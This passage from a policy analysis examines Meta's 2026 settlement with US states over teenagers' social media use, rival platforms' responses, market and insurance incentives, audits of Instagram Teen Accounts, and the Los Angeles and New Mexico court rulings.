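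Meta does reasonably well either way. It keeps the $5.3 billion if its rivals refuse, and if they join, they face the same limits. Swift and Dinzeo (2026), in *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice*, note that Meta's core recommendation business remains largely intact. But if its rivals join, the contingent payments would cost Meta about $530 million a year, spread evenly over ten years. If Zuckerberg's testimony is right, that is more than a quarter of the most Meta can be earning from advertising to teenagers worldwide. The advertising it might regain from TikTok and YouTube would probably not cover that. Meta has more to gain if restrictions on its rivals stop a generation from growing up loyal to them.

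### How the rivals responded

On the day of the settlement, Meta argued in its *Open letter to TikTok and YouTube to join us in supporting teens* (2026) that the protections will work fully only if both rivals adopt them, because teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another". The letter does not mention Snap. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta’s Newspaper Ad Blitz Ups Pressure on Social Media Rivals*, Meta then bought newspaper advertisements with the same message, and Bonta said the states wanted Snap to take similar steps.

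Swift (2026) reported in *TikTok, YouTube, Snap hold key to ultimate success of US states' deal* that two days after the settlement, rivals YouTube, TikTok and Snap had not said whether they would make similar changes.

YouTube refused to join the Meta settlement in late September. Its chief executive, Neal Mohan, said the company had invested heavily in safety and already let parents limit their children's time, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube refuses to join Meta settlement on teen harms*. YouTube has some grounds for wanting its own rules, because teenagers also use it for lessons and long programmes. But a control that parents have to find and switch on will reach far fewer teenagers than a default, as Instagram's break reminder showed. YouTube is also well placed to gain viewing time if Meta's limits drive teenagers elsewhere, though Mohan's public reasons cannot show how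 much this influenced the refusal.

On 25 September, days before a scheduled trial, TikTok settled separately with Alabama and agreed to a two-hour daily limit for teenagers there, pauses after 15 minutes of use and stricter age checks, according to CNA's *TikTok reaches first state settlement over teen safety claims* (2026). Keller found that some of the wording was identical to that in Meta's agreement but judged TikTok's product commitments weak by comparison. A two-hour limit in one state also falls well short of the one-hour limit that Meta's trigger requires.

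TikTok's agreement, which also has a trigger, gives Alabama $116.2 million up front and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle with TikTok. Jones (2026), in *TikTok reaches first state settlement over teen safety claims*, puts the number at 40 other attorneys general. This gives Alabama a reason to persuade other states to accept TikTok's weaker terms, although the states that settled with Meta have a reason to hold out for stricter ones. The timing suggests that the approaching trial influenced TikTok more than Meta's letter did.

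As of 25 November 2026, Meta's settlement still did not cover YouTube, TikTok or Snapchat, and the conditions for the extra payments had not been met. Snap had agreed to the safety ratings but had not publicly accepted Meta's limits.

### Do teenagers simply move to another app?

Meta was making this argument long before the settlement. In written testimony for Instagram in 2021, Mosseri told a Senate committee that more American teenagers used TikTok and YouTube than Instagram, and that safety was therefore a challenge for the whole industry. The argument could be true, but it is also convenient for Meta, which can use it to justify waiting for competitors to act and, once Meta faces restrictions, to argue that competitors should face them too.

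The figures from Hale and colleagues support the case for common rules, but they come from old records of people who had not faced a limit. A limit on Meta alone would miss most heavy users even if no teenager switched apps in response. Hale described the results as the maximum number of teenagers the rules might affect. The table shows what some of the other rules would have removed.

| Rule | Meta's apps only | All five platforms |
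|---|---|---|
| Two-hour limit, on heavy-use days | 58 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Midnight to 6am block, on nights with late use | 10 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Late-night notifications | 9 | 25 |
| School-hours notifications | 14 | 37 |

Whether a limit on one app helps depends on how much time moves and where it goes:

harm avoided per minute removed = harm per minute on the restricted app − share displaced × harm per minute elsewhere

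If other feeds are equally harmful and half of the 58 minutes moves to them, the teenager still avoids 29 minutes' worth of harm. The benefit disappears only if every minute moves. If the other app is twice as harmful, a limit does more harm than good once more than half of the time moves. Meta's claim defeats the case for acting alone only if teenagers would move nearly all of their time, or move it somewhere worse. Neither the outages nor the records of past use show that they would.

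Meta also says that teenagers move among dozens of apps a day. If so, even if TikTok and YouTube joined Meta in restricting teenagers, they could still move to Snapchat, games, streaming services and many other apps. The argument that restricted teenagers will go elsewhere therefore supports rules that cover their total time across apps better than it supports a deal among three companies.

Better evidence may come soon. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that the settlement gives Meta six months to make the product changes, which puts the deadline in late February 2027. The new limits will apply only in participating states, and Florida is still fighting Meta in court. If teenagers' TikTok use then rises in Georgia but not in Florida, some of the time they used to spend on Meta's apps has probably moved to TikTok. Researchers would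 also need to track total screen time, because TikTok could gain ten minutes while teenagers gave up thirty on Instagram.

Displacement matters much less for protections that do not limit time on an app. A girl who stops getting Instagram notifications during a lesson does not open TikTok to get them there. Meta's apps accounted for about a fifth of the teenagers' social media use but more than a third of the notifications that the rules would have blocked, so Meta could have prevented many interruptions without waiting for its rivals. Private accounts would likewise have blocked unwanted contact from strangers on Instagram in 2020 whatever TikTok did, although a New Mexico judge declined to restrict features that Meta's rivals also use.

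## Can markets correct the harm without legal compulsion?

Competition makes it expensive for a platform to restrict teenagers when its rivals don't, but it can also make products safer if customers want safety and can recognise it. In 1995 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, began crashing new cars into an off-centre barrier and publishing a rating for each model. Many early models did badly. Within about fifteen years almost every new model earned the top rating, although no law required manufacturers to pass the test.

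For social media to improve in the same way, families would have to know which products harm their children and be able to switch to better ones. Enough families would have to switch, or pay for safety, to affect a company's profits. The company would also have to gain more from meeting this demand than it lost from reduced viewing time.

Companies may also make products safer because they expect lawsuits or new laws. Teenagers can benefit just as much from such changes, but the pressure comes from courts and legislatures and could fade if those institutions lost interest. The market has corrected a harm only if the company would have acted without that threat. According to Fortune, Meta argued at the Oakland trial that it "has a responsibility to act on its own".

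### What parents can see

Car buyers could compare crash ratings before choosing a model. A mother can see that her son is on his phone at midnight, but not what the feed has shown him or how he would have slept with a different app. *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), a study by the campaign group Fairplay with the former Meta engineer Arturo Béjar and academic researchers, tested what Instagram's supervision tools reveal. Instagram recommended violent and self-harm videos to a test account in a teenager's name, but the linked parent's account did not show this.

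The companies know far more, but publishing it can hurt them. Béjar testified in Oakland that Meta had surveyed users about experiences such as bullying but instead published estimates of how much content broke its rules. He said this created "a false impression of safety", according to OPB. Daily Journal's *Instagram chief pressed on efforts to limit 'exposure' to teen safety concerns* (2026) describes internal messages about edits to a presentation on young people's well-being. Staff mentioned "litigation risk" and wanting to avoid "more facebook files", apparently a reference to 2021 press reports based on leaked company research. The threat of lawsuits can therefore make a company more secretive about its research as well as more careful with its product.

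### Leaving in protest, and leaving for something better

Teenagers do abandon platforms. Pew Research Center surveys found that 71% of American teenagers used Facebook in 2014–15 and only 32% in 2022. Over the same period Instagram's share rose from 52% to 62%, and TikTok reached 67%. Many of those who left Facebook therefore stayed with Meta. They probably moved more for friends and entertainment than for safety. Meta responded to the threat of losing teenagers by making its apps more entertaining, including by building Reels, but the threat gave it no comparable reason to add a night-time limit.

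Users who quit in protest have had less effect. In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, and a campaign urged people to delete their accounts. Pew later found that 26% of adult American users had deleted the app from their phones in the previous year. Yet Facebook had 185 million daily users in the United States and Canada that summer, one million more than at the end of 2017. People who delete the app can still use the website or reinstall the app later.

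### What parents ask for and what they use

Parents say they want safer products, but few use the tools platforms offer. Evan Spiegel, Snap's chief executive, told a Senate committee in January 2024 that about 400,000 of Snapchat's roughly 20 million American teenage users, or about 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's. *Meta executive, Tennessee expert offer different views of teen protection priorities* (Swift, 2026) reports that Melissa Hunt, a psychologist who testified for Tennessee in its case against Meta, said Instagram's parental controls had very low adoption. Mosseri could not recall whether Meta had ever published the share of teenage accounts that use them, according to SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool*.

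Some parents have presumably looked at the tools and decided to trust their children. Others don't know the tools exist or don't want another argument at home. A company that looked only at the 2% would conclude that parents don't care much about safety, just as Meta concluded that teenagers didn't want break reminders.

Parents can also act together. Wait Until 8th, an American campaign, asks them to promise not to give a child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, at about 14. The pledge takes effect only when ten families in the same school year have signed, which spares children the isolation of being the only one without a phone, the reason individual limits are so unpopular. This needs no law, but it works by delaying when children join the platforms, and gives the platforms little reason to redesign their feeds for children who already use them.

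### Advertisers

Advertisers may have more power over the companies than users do, because they pay for the feeds. The largest test of that power came in July 2020, when more than 1,000 companies, including Verizon and The North Face, stopped advertising on Facebook. The campaign, Stop Hate for Profit, was about hate speech rather than teenagers. Facebook's revenue that quarter was $21.5 billion, 22% more than a year earlier.

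Facebook's hundred biggest advertisers had brought in only 16% of its revenue in the previous quarter. Millions of small businesses kept buying ads, and during the pandemic many had few other ways to reach customers. The ad auction also limits the damage from a boycott, because the next-highest bidder takes each empty slot. If all hundred had left and other bidders had filled their slots at 80% of the price, revenue would have fallen by about 3%.

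Facebook did make concessions, such as agreeing to an outside audit of how well it kept advertisements away from harmful posts. Those posts were a problem for the advertisers themselves, who did not want their brands to appear beside racist content. They have no similar interest in a time limit for teenagers, because it would reduce the attention they are buying.

A new boycott would also carry more legal risk. In August 2024 X sued the World Federation of Advertisers and several of its members, alleging that they had illegally agreed to withhold advertising. The federation closed its brand-safety group within days.

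### Shareholders

Meta's ordinary shareholders have little power to force a change. Zuckerberg owns about an eighth of the company but controls about 61% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. In 2024 other investors proposed that Meta set targets for child safety and report on them every year. The proposal failed with about 18% of the vote. If Zuckerberg voted against it, that was nearly half of the votes he did not control.

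Investors had a better result at Apple. In January 2018 the investment firm Jana Partners and the California teachers' pension fund, which together held about $2 billion of Apple shares, sent the company a letter asking it to help parents limit children's iPhone use. In June Apple announced Screen Time, which lets parents set daily limits for apps. The letter may not have caused the change, because Apple said soon afterwards that it was already planning new parental controls. Apple earns most of its money from selling devices, so it loses very little when a child uses an iPhone for an hour less. Similar limits at Meta would reduce its advertising revenue, so many of its shareholders may not want them.

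### Insurers

Insurers can push companies to make safer products by charging more to cover risky ones. Meta had general liability insurance, which covers a company when someone sues it over an accident. On 27 February 2026, Delaware judge Sheldon Rennie ruled that Meta's insurers, including Hartford and Chubb, did not have to pay for its defence in the social media cases. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Court Holds That Insurers Have No Duty To Defend* (2026) explains that the ruling affects thousands of lawsuits and applies California law.

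Rennie reasoned that the lawsuits accuse Meta of deliberately building features such as autoplay and infinite scroll to hold young users' attention. Even the negligence claims described "deliberate acts rather than accidents", according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Loses Insurance for Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2026). The ruling does not decide whether the allegations are true or whether insurers must help pay any damages. Recamara (2026), in *Meta's insurers already won't defend it*, points out that the plaintiffs focus on design partly because American law protects platforms from most claims over what their users post. Focusing on design gets a case past that protection, but it also helps the insurers avoid paying.

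In June, Meta asked the Delaware Supreme Court to review the decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Appeals Social Media Addiction Liability Insurance Ruling* (2026). Law360's *Google's Calif. Forum Win Sets Stage For MDL Coverage Fight* reports that Google can argue for its own coverage in California, before a different judge, so it may do better than Meta.

A platform that loses its insurance should become more careful. Suppose a protective change loses $30 million a year in advertising revenue but reduces expected legal costs from $100 million to $50 million. A platform with full insurance at a fixed premium would lose $30 million from the change, because the insurer would get all the legal savings. An uninsured platform would gain $20 million.

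However, that incentive comes from the courts, because without lawsuits there would be no legal costs to save. The ruling may also leave insurers with less reason to check whether feeds are safe. Car insurers had a reason to fund crash tests because they paid for the crashes. If insurers do not have to pay for harm from a feed's design, they have no similar reason to test feeds or offer lower premiums for safer ones.

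### Safer alternatives

Another company could offer a safer service and attract the families who want it. BeReal, a French app launched in 2020, asked users once a day to take an unfiltered photograph within two minutes. It had no advertisements, and the daily prompt gave people little reason to scroll for hours. In 2022 it was among the most downloaded apps in the United States, and TikTok copied the idea. Outside estimates showed daily use falling steeply the following year, though BeReal disputed them. The games company Voodoo bought it in 2024 for €500 million and later introduced advertising. BeReal's design was also a commercial weakness, because an app that people are meant to open briefly has little time to show advertisements.

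Large platforms have built separate products for children. In 2017 Meta launched Messenger Kids, a messaging service in which parents approve a child's contacts. Tech Brew's *Meta’s what-if for tweens* (2026) reports that it grew partly out of internal ideas for younger users, so the company may also have hoped to win customers early. Even so, Meta built it before the current wave of lawsuits, and many parents chose it. In 2019 Meta had to fix a flaw that had let children join group chats with people their parents had not approved. Parents had no practical way to find such a flaw themselves.

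Messenger Kids is also for children who are too young for Instagram. At 13 they can move to the main apps, where their friends already are. Teenagers cannot pay to avoid advertising on those apps either. When Meta introduced ad-free subscriptions in Europe in 2023, it sold them only to adults.

### Instagram Teen Accounts

The most important voluntary reform so far is Instagram Teen Accounts, which Meta launched in September 2024. Meta moves users it believes to be under 18 into accounts with stricter defaults. The accounts are private, accept messages only from people the teenager follows or is already connected to, and limit sensitive content. Users get a reminder to leave the app after 60 minutes of use in a day, and notifications are silent from 10pm to 7am. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen these settings. A parent who sets up supervision can also cap daily use and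 see whom the teenager has messaged in the past week.

In April 2025 Meta went further and stopped under-16s from broadcasting live without a parent's approval. Meta says it has since begun to base the content filter on film ratings for ages 13 and over. PPC Land reports that there were at least 54 million active Teen Accounts by April 2025. By that September, Meta was counting hundreds of millions.

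These settings are on by default, so they avoid the low uptake of earlier tools. Quiet Mode, an optional feature that silences notifications at night, had reached only 8.7% of the accounts in an internal count shown to the Oakland jury. Teen Accounts silence notifications at night by default for every teenager whose age Meta knows.

Meta's public evidence that Teen Accounts work is weak. In an Ipsos (2025) poll commissioned by Meta, 94% of American parents of teenagers called the accounts helpful, and 85% thought they would make it easier to help their children have good experiences. In a second Ipsos (2025) poll, of 1,000 parents, 96% thought a stricter optional content setting would help families who wanted more restrictions. These polls show that parents like the idea, but parents can't easily tell whether a filter works.

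In March, June and July 2025, Béjar and the academic group Cybersecurity for Democracy tested 47 of the features on Meta's list of 53 safety announcements. They created accounts for imaginary teenagers, parents and strangers, then acted out realistic situations, such as an adult writing to a child who does not follow them. A feature failed if it was no longer available or the testers could get round it in less than three minutes.

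| Area | Features tested | Failed | Worked with serious limits | Worked as described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted contact and bullying | 24 | 13 | 6 | 5 |
| Sensitive content | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Time spent and compulsive use | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| All areas, including age checks | 47 | 30 | 9 | 8 |

In March an adult account could message a teenager who did not follow it. Meta seems to have fixed this before the later tests. The promised late-night reminders never appeared. To reduce notifications, a teenager had to review 50 switches on ten screens. The testers also found no setting for Take a Break, although Mosseri later testified that Meta had made the feature a default in 2024. Both accounts could be right if the 60-minute notice replaced the older reminder.

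Fortune (2026) reports that Meta called the study "misleading, dangerously speculative" and said it misrepresented the company's work on safety. The study's design does make the failure rate look high. Meta's list of features was a collection of press releases, and nine of the features seemed to have been discontinued. Without those nine, 21 of 38 failed, or 55% instead of 64%. A filter that a determined 15-year-old can bypass in two minutes may still protect one who isn't trying to get around it. Fairplay was also campaigning for a federal children's safety law, though Cybersecurity for Democracy took no position on legislation. But none of this explains why a strict content filter let through the graphic material that the testers recorded.

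More than half of the 86 safety features tested in the New York University audit of four platforms failed, which suggests that the problem is not confined to Meta. According to Egypt Independent, the researchers tested the protections using accounts with minors' birth dates, and used accounts for adults aged 25 and over to test whether strangers could get through. Horváth's (2026) *A közösségi oldalak gyerekvédelmi funkcióinak 60 százaléka elbukott egy független teszten* reports that, of the 51 features that failed, 34 did not protect users adequately, nine could not be triggered and eight were too hard to find. The features against bullying and compulsive use did worst. Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing* shows that adult accounts on Snapchat could find and message teenagers without restriction. The audit did not cover supervision tools in parents' own accounts,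 and the platforms dispute several of its findings.

Neither test measured how often real teenagers come to harm. About a year after the launch, three advocacy groups surveyed Instagram users aged 13 to 15. *Instagram Promised to Become Safer For Teens. Researchers Say It's Not Working* (Alter, 2025) reports that nearly 60% had encountered unsafe content and unwanted messages in the previous six months. Meta called the survey "deeply subjective" and said that teenagers in these accounts were seeing less sensitive content, getting less unwanted contact and spending less time on Instagram at night. The survey had no earlier figures to compare with and Meta gave no numbers, so the survey's findings and Meta's claims could both be true.

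Meta could settle much of this by comparing what teenagers experienced in the countries where it introduced Teen Accounts first with what they experienced in countries that got them months later, using the survey questions Béjar's team once worked on. If the results were good, publishing them would be excellent advertising. Meta has offered opinion polls instead, which is weak evidence that the results are disappointing, though its lawyers may simply advise against publishing any research.

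### How much was voluntary?

No law required Meta to launch Teen Accounts in the form it chose, and launching them probably hurt its business somewhat. PPC Land notes that the restrictions reduce the space where advertisers can reach teenagers. Miki Rothschild, a Meta executive, told the Nashville court that the company had made business sacrifices for teenagers' safety and collected less data about them.

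But Meta was under legal pressure. Dozens of states had sued it eleven months earlier, and the launch came just before a congressional committee considered the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill that would make platforms responsible for preventing certain harms to minors. The states argued at trial that Meta's safety launches followed the litigation calendar more closely than its research (The Next Web, *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram’s Take a Break feature helped less*). Testimony from George Volichenko, the former data scientist, is stronger evidence than the timing because it comes from inside the company. He said he was told that Instagram's mental well-being team existed mainly to protect Meta in upcoming lawsuits (Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature*).

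Steve Wood, a former deputy head of Britain's data protection regulator, counted 128 changes for children's safety and privacy that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced between 2017 and 2024. 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* describes all 128 as made either in anticipation of regulation or after it. That doesn't rule out other motives, since any change in those years came before or after some law. The jump to a peak of 42 changes in 2021 is more persuasive evidence of regulation's effect, because Britain began that year to enforce a design code that required high-privacy defaults for children.

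Wood's second study covered 2024 to 2026. In *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, Posos Devrani (2026) notes that defaults had made up about half of the four companies' earlier changes, but tools for users and parents were now the largest group. The companies may have already introduced the easiest defaults. They may also have learned that a new parental control satisfies regulators and barely reduces viewing time, because so few parents switch it on.

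Meta seems to have introduced Teen Accounts mainly to reduce its legal risk, and partly in response to parents' complaints and bad publicity. It also applied them in countries where nobody was suing it, perhaps because one worldwide product is simpler to run or because it expected laws there too. The accounts show that a platform can impose default settings on hundreds of millions of teenagers and remain very profitable, but they are poor evidence that it would do so if the lawsuits and bills disappeared.

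### Why a well-informed family may not be enough

Economists would explain the market's failure in two ways, which call for different remedies. The first is imperfect information. Families may allow too much use because they cannot see what it does to their children. The second is an externality, meaning that some of the harm falls on other people. A teenager who messages friends until one in the morning may keep them awake because they feel they must answer, and a teacher then has several tired pupils.

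The invented figures below, in cents, describe an hour of late-night scrolling that is bad for society in both cases.

| | Family cannot see the harm | Others bear half of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the teenager | 20 | 20 |
| Profit to the platform | 6 | 6 |
| Harm to the teenager | 30 | 15 |
| Harm the family notices | 10 | 15 |
| Harm to other people | 0 | 15 |
| Net value to everyone | −4 | −4 |

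Suppose a family values a child's hour on a feed at 20 and believes the harm is 10, when it is actually 30. The parents allow the hour, but would stop it if they knew the true harm. The remedy is better information, such as independent tests, safety ratings or researchers' access to platform data.

When others bear half of the harm, a family that knows everything about its own child still allows the hour, because the hour is worth 20 cents to the family and its share of the harm is only 15. Better information would not change that decision, but a common limit would. A tax or legal liability that charged the platform 15 cents for the harm to others would also work, because the platform earns only 6 cents from the hour and would then prefer not to offer it.

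Such a charge can eliminate hours that benefit society. If the harm to others were 8 cents, the hour would be worth 3 cents to society as a whole. But the platform would still drop it, because the charge would exceed the platform's profit and the platform receives none of the teenager's 20 cents of enjoyment.

The best evidence of an externality is the experiment in which American college students who used TikTok were willing to pay for everyone to leave together. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues have since published it, with slightly revised figures, as *Product market traps in social media* (*American Economic Review*, 2026). They report that users would pay an average of $55 to keep TikTok for four weeks, but only $39 if fewer people on campus used it. When asked why they used an app they wished would disappear, students most often mentioned the fear of missing out.

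These students already knew that TikTok made them worse off, but they kept using it because others did, so a label or other information alone would not have freed them. A company in this position can also gain users by making life worse for people without an account, for example by hiding posts from anyone who has not signed in. Bursztyn and colleagues think their results support taxes and age restrictions, and especially rules against features that penalise non-users. Such rules would make it easier to stay off the app while leaving people free to use it.

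Teenagers probably face both problems at once, along with the weak self-control that makes even well-informed people scroll for longer than they planned. Safety ratings might help parents choose between apps, but they could not stop a child from feeling left out of the one everyone else uses.

### The case for restraint

A government can also make things worse, and there are good reasons to let families and companies try other solutions first. The evidence of serious harm is uncertain, and the benefits of social media are real. Parents know their children better than a legislature does. A two-hour limit might help one 14-year-old sleep but cut another off from the only friends who share their interests. Many teenagers already limit their own use. In a Pew survey published in 2025, 44% of American teenagers said they had cut back on social media.

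Researchers can also learn what works by comparing different products, such as an app with a six-second wait and one with a calmer feed. A law that requires a particular design may impose the same mistake on every platform, and legislatures are slow to correct mistakes.

Regulation also has drawbacks. Age checks can require users to hand over more personal data, and Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told NPR that government rules could also infringe young people's right to speak and find information. The checks may not work well either. After Britain introduced child-safety rules in July 2025, almost half of the children in an early study thought age checks were easy to get round, and about a third said they had done it. More than a quarter of parents had let their children get round them.

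Rules can also protect the largest companies from competition, because a small firm must pay for lawyers and age checks from far less revenue. Rebecca Janssen and other economists estimated that the European Union's 2018 privacy law drove about a third of apps from Google's app store and halved the number of new ones. Some of the lost apps may have been bad for privacy, but a safer rival to Instagram would face similar costs.

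Large companies may do only what the rules demand. According to an internal Meta document shown to the Oakland jury, the company sometimes complied "in the most minimal or literal way possible" and sometimes accepted a fine instead. In Britain, a platform that follows the regulator's codes is treated as having met its legal duty. Posos Devrani argues that this turns the codes into an upper limit on what companies do.

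Meta makes a version of this argument. In July 2025, five months before Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect, it invited parent influencers to an "Instagram Safety Camp" in Sydney. A Meta executive told them that bans risked "pushing teens into places that are less safe" and that parental supervision worked better, according to Tech Transparency Project's *Inside Meta’s Global Playbook for Fighting Child Safety Laws* (2026). Bans do carry that risk, though Meta had an obvious interest in saying so.

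These objections are strong against bans and identity checks but much weaker against regulation in general. While so few families use parental tools, those tools cannot replace good defaults. The large platforms have spent years copying each other's feeds, which weakens the hope for a variety of products. Uncertainty about the harm is a reason to investigate it, which the companies could do quickly and outsiders cannot. A law requiring platforms to publish their experiments on minors' accounts would not dictate the design of any feed or require anyone to show identification. It would also give parents and investors some information about the products' safety, as crash tests did for car buyers.

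## How far have courts and laws changed the incentives?

In March 2026 two American juries found against Meta in cases about young users. In August a New Mexico judge ordered the company to limit teenagers' time on its platforms, and it settled with nearly every state. The guaranteed payments in that settlement will cost Meta about 0.5% of its advertising revenue each year. If Mark Zuckerberg's testimony is right, Meta earns at most about twice that from advertising to teenagers. Binding limits and the threat of further lawsuits give Meta a reason to shorten teenagers' visits, but the payments alone do not, because it owes the money however long teenagers scroll.

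### Suing over design

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, shields online services from most liability for what their users post. If a girl developed an eating disorder after watching dieting videos, her parents usually could not sue the platform for carrying the videos.

Lawyers got round Section 230, which protects platforms from liability for what users post, by suing over features the companies had built, such as autoplay, infinite scroll and notifications. A federal appeals court had accepted a similar argument in 2021, in a case brought against Snap by the parents of young men who died in a high-speed crash. They sued over a filter that displayed the user's speed. Snap had designed the filter, and the danger did not depend on what anyone posted. The New Mexico Department of Justice says in slides about its case against Meta that the state "deliberately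 did not sue Meta as a publisher". The court rejected Meta's Section 230 defence in May 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico court orders Meta to establish $567 million fund*.

Design and content are hard to separate, though. Autoplay that serves guitar lessons is unlikely to cause an eating disorder, so a plaintiff who blames autoplay for one is partly blaming the videos too. Lost sleep is easier to attribute to design, because a teenager who scrolls until two in the morning is tired the next day whatever the videos showed.

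### The Los Angeles verdict

The first individual's case to reach a jury was that of Kaley, who was 20 and said her addiction to social media began in childhood. The Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

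In June the judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to order a new trial, and both companies filed notices of appeal in July. Their lawyers had argued throughout the trial that some of the evidence concerned matters that Section 230 protects. If an appeal court agrees, thousands of similar claims will lose much of their value.

Only one individual's case in Los Angeles had produced a verdict by early November. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that the next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and that the first school district chosen settled with all the companies. A trial of two more teenagers' claims began in late October, but Meta settled with both, and Snap did the same on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). These settlements spare the companies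 another public verdict, but they also leave outsiders unsure what a typical claim is worth.

### New Mexico's penalties

A New Mexico jury considered whether Meta had misled young people about the risks of its apps. The state's Unfair Practices Act sets a maximum penalty for each violation, so the jury had to determine the number of violations. The judge told jurors to count the under-18s in New Mexico who had used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. They decided on 75,000 and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million, according to New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). Instagram alone had about 195,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in the state in March 2024.

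A penalty of $5,000 is far more than the $270 to $350 that Meta's internal estimates gave as a young teenager's lifetime value. If Meta expected even a 7% chance of paying $5,000 for each teenager it recruited, the expected penalty would cancel out the higher of those values:

break-even probability = lifetime value / penalty = 350 / 5,000 = 7%

However, the jury punished misleading statements, so a company could reduce this risk by publishing clear warnings and leaving its feed unchanged. It could also say less about safety in public.

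Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the state's claim that Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something the whole community shares, such as public health. MediaPost's *Judge Fines Meta $567M For Creating 'Nuisance'* reports that he ruled for the state on 6 August because the platforms' "purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", including in ways that harm teenagers. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million to reduce the harm, and to limit under-18s in New Mexico to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined.

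The order's limit of 90 hours a month averages three hours a day, but a teenager could spend six hours on the apps every Saturday and Sunday and still have nearly two hours for each weekday. The order also requires warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots and barriers between minors and adults they don't know. The measures run for five years (Sinkewicz, 2026, *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*). Huamani and Schuettler report that Meta has no deadline for introducing them and said it would appeal.

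The evidence of harm will probably be an issue in that appeal. The judge relied on a Surgeon General's advisory, but Techdirt's *New Mexico Judge Appoints Himself Meta's New Product Manager* objects that the advisory says only that engaging features have "the potential to encourage excessive use". The judge also had an estimate from Zachary Ward, an expert in health statistics, that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem they would not have had without social media. Ward used a 2023 state survey and could adjust only for other causes that the survey had measured. A civil court asks what is more likely than not, so it can accept such an estimate even if researchers remain unconvinced about its size.

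### Why the judge left the feed alone

Judge Biedscheid found that Meta's engaging features harm teenagers, but did not order any change to infinite scroll, autoplay or algorithmic recommendations. One reason was that restricting these features risked violating Section 230 and the First Amendment, because they have a "direct effect" on how content is presented, according to the order quoted in Pixel Envy's *Judge Orders Meta to Create $567M Abatement Fund for Child Harms*. A monthly time limit, by contrast, applies whatever the app is showing.

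His other reason was that rivals use the same features, and restricting only Meta "could harm the viability of Meta and its platforms", according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico*. He left industry-wide rules to legislatures and government agencies.

The competitive argument is weak for this order. New Mexico has about 0.6% of the American population, and teenagers bring in less than 1% of Meta's advertising revenue worldwide. Turning off autoplay for minors there could not threaten Meta's survival. The argument becomes stronger if dozens of other courts copy the order while TikTok and YouTube remain free to use the same features.

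A jury can therefore make a company pay damages for a feature that a judge may be unwilling to order it to remove. The company can keep the feature if it earns more than the likely damages.

### What Meta agreed with the states

Meta's settlement with the states avoids some of these legal problems because the company agreed to its terms. A federal judge in Oakland entered it as a consent judgment on 26 August, so a court can enforce it even though Meta admitted no wrongdoing. It covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories.

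The table sets out the main product changes for teenagers, based on PPC Land's detailed account of the judgment.

| Subject | What Meta must do | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | Set a two-hour limit across Facebook and Instagram | Messaging, settings and videos of 22 minutes or more do not count |
| Night use | Block the apps from midnight to 6am | Messaging and settings still work |
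| Notifications | Silence them from 10pm to 7am and during weekday school hours | Security alerts at any time, and message alerts during school hours |
| Breaks | Interrupt use at 60 and 90 minutes, and show a notice after 15 minutes of continuous use | Meta can redesign the interruptions if they remain prominent |
| Likes | Hide the counts on teenagers' own posts and other people's | A supervising parent can turn them back on |
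| Feed | Offer a non-personalised feed | The personalised feed stays unless the teenager or a parent switches |
| Autoplay | Provide an off switch within three taps or swipes | Autoplay stays on unless the teenager or a parent turns it off |

Only a parent can loosen the time limit or the night block. Meta must also ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, which were the subject of an internal dispute in 2019 and 2020. The settlement also requires the company to answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours and forbids it to make misleading claims about safety (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026).

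The exclusions make the two-hour limit looser than it sounds. Suppose a girl spends three hours on Instagram, including 40 minutes of messaging and a 25-minute video. Only 115 minutes count, so she never reaches the limit. Leaving out messages is well justified because British families who tried a 15-minute limit found that it cut off conversations, and Meta gives a similar reason. The 22-minute rule treats long videos more like television programmes, and Meta cannot bring a video up to that length by joining short clips or adding a still image. The app also cannot suggest that a teenager who has reached the limit switch to messaging or a long video.

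The feed option is likely to attract more users than a setting hidden in a menu. Meta must offer it within ten days of identifying a new teenage account and repeat the offer every 90 days, unless the teenager turns the reminders off. Meta must not preselect an answer. Most teenagers may still refuse, because accepting means losing recommendations they enjoy. Jennifer King of Stanford pointed out to Bansal and Hendrix that the judgment does not restrict infinite scroll.

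### Age checks and the audit

All of these protections depend on age assurance. Within a year, Meta must apply at least one age-assurance method to every user in the participating states. Commercial products may misclassify no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds as adults, while the limit for Meta's own methods is 7% in the first year and 5% in the second.

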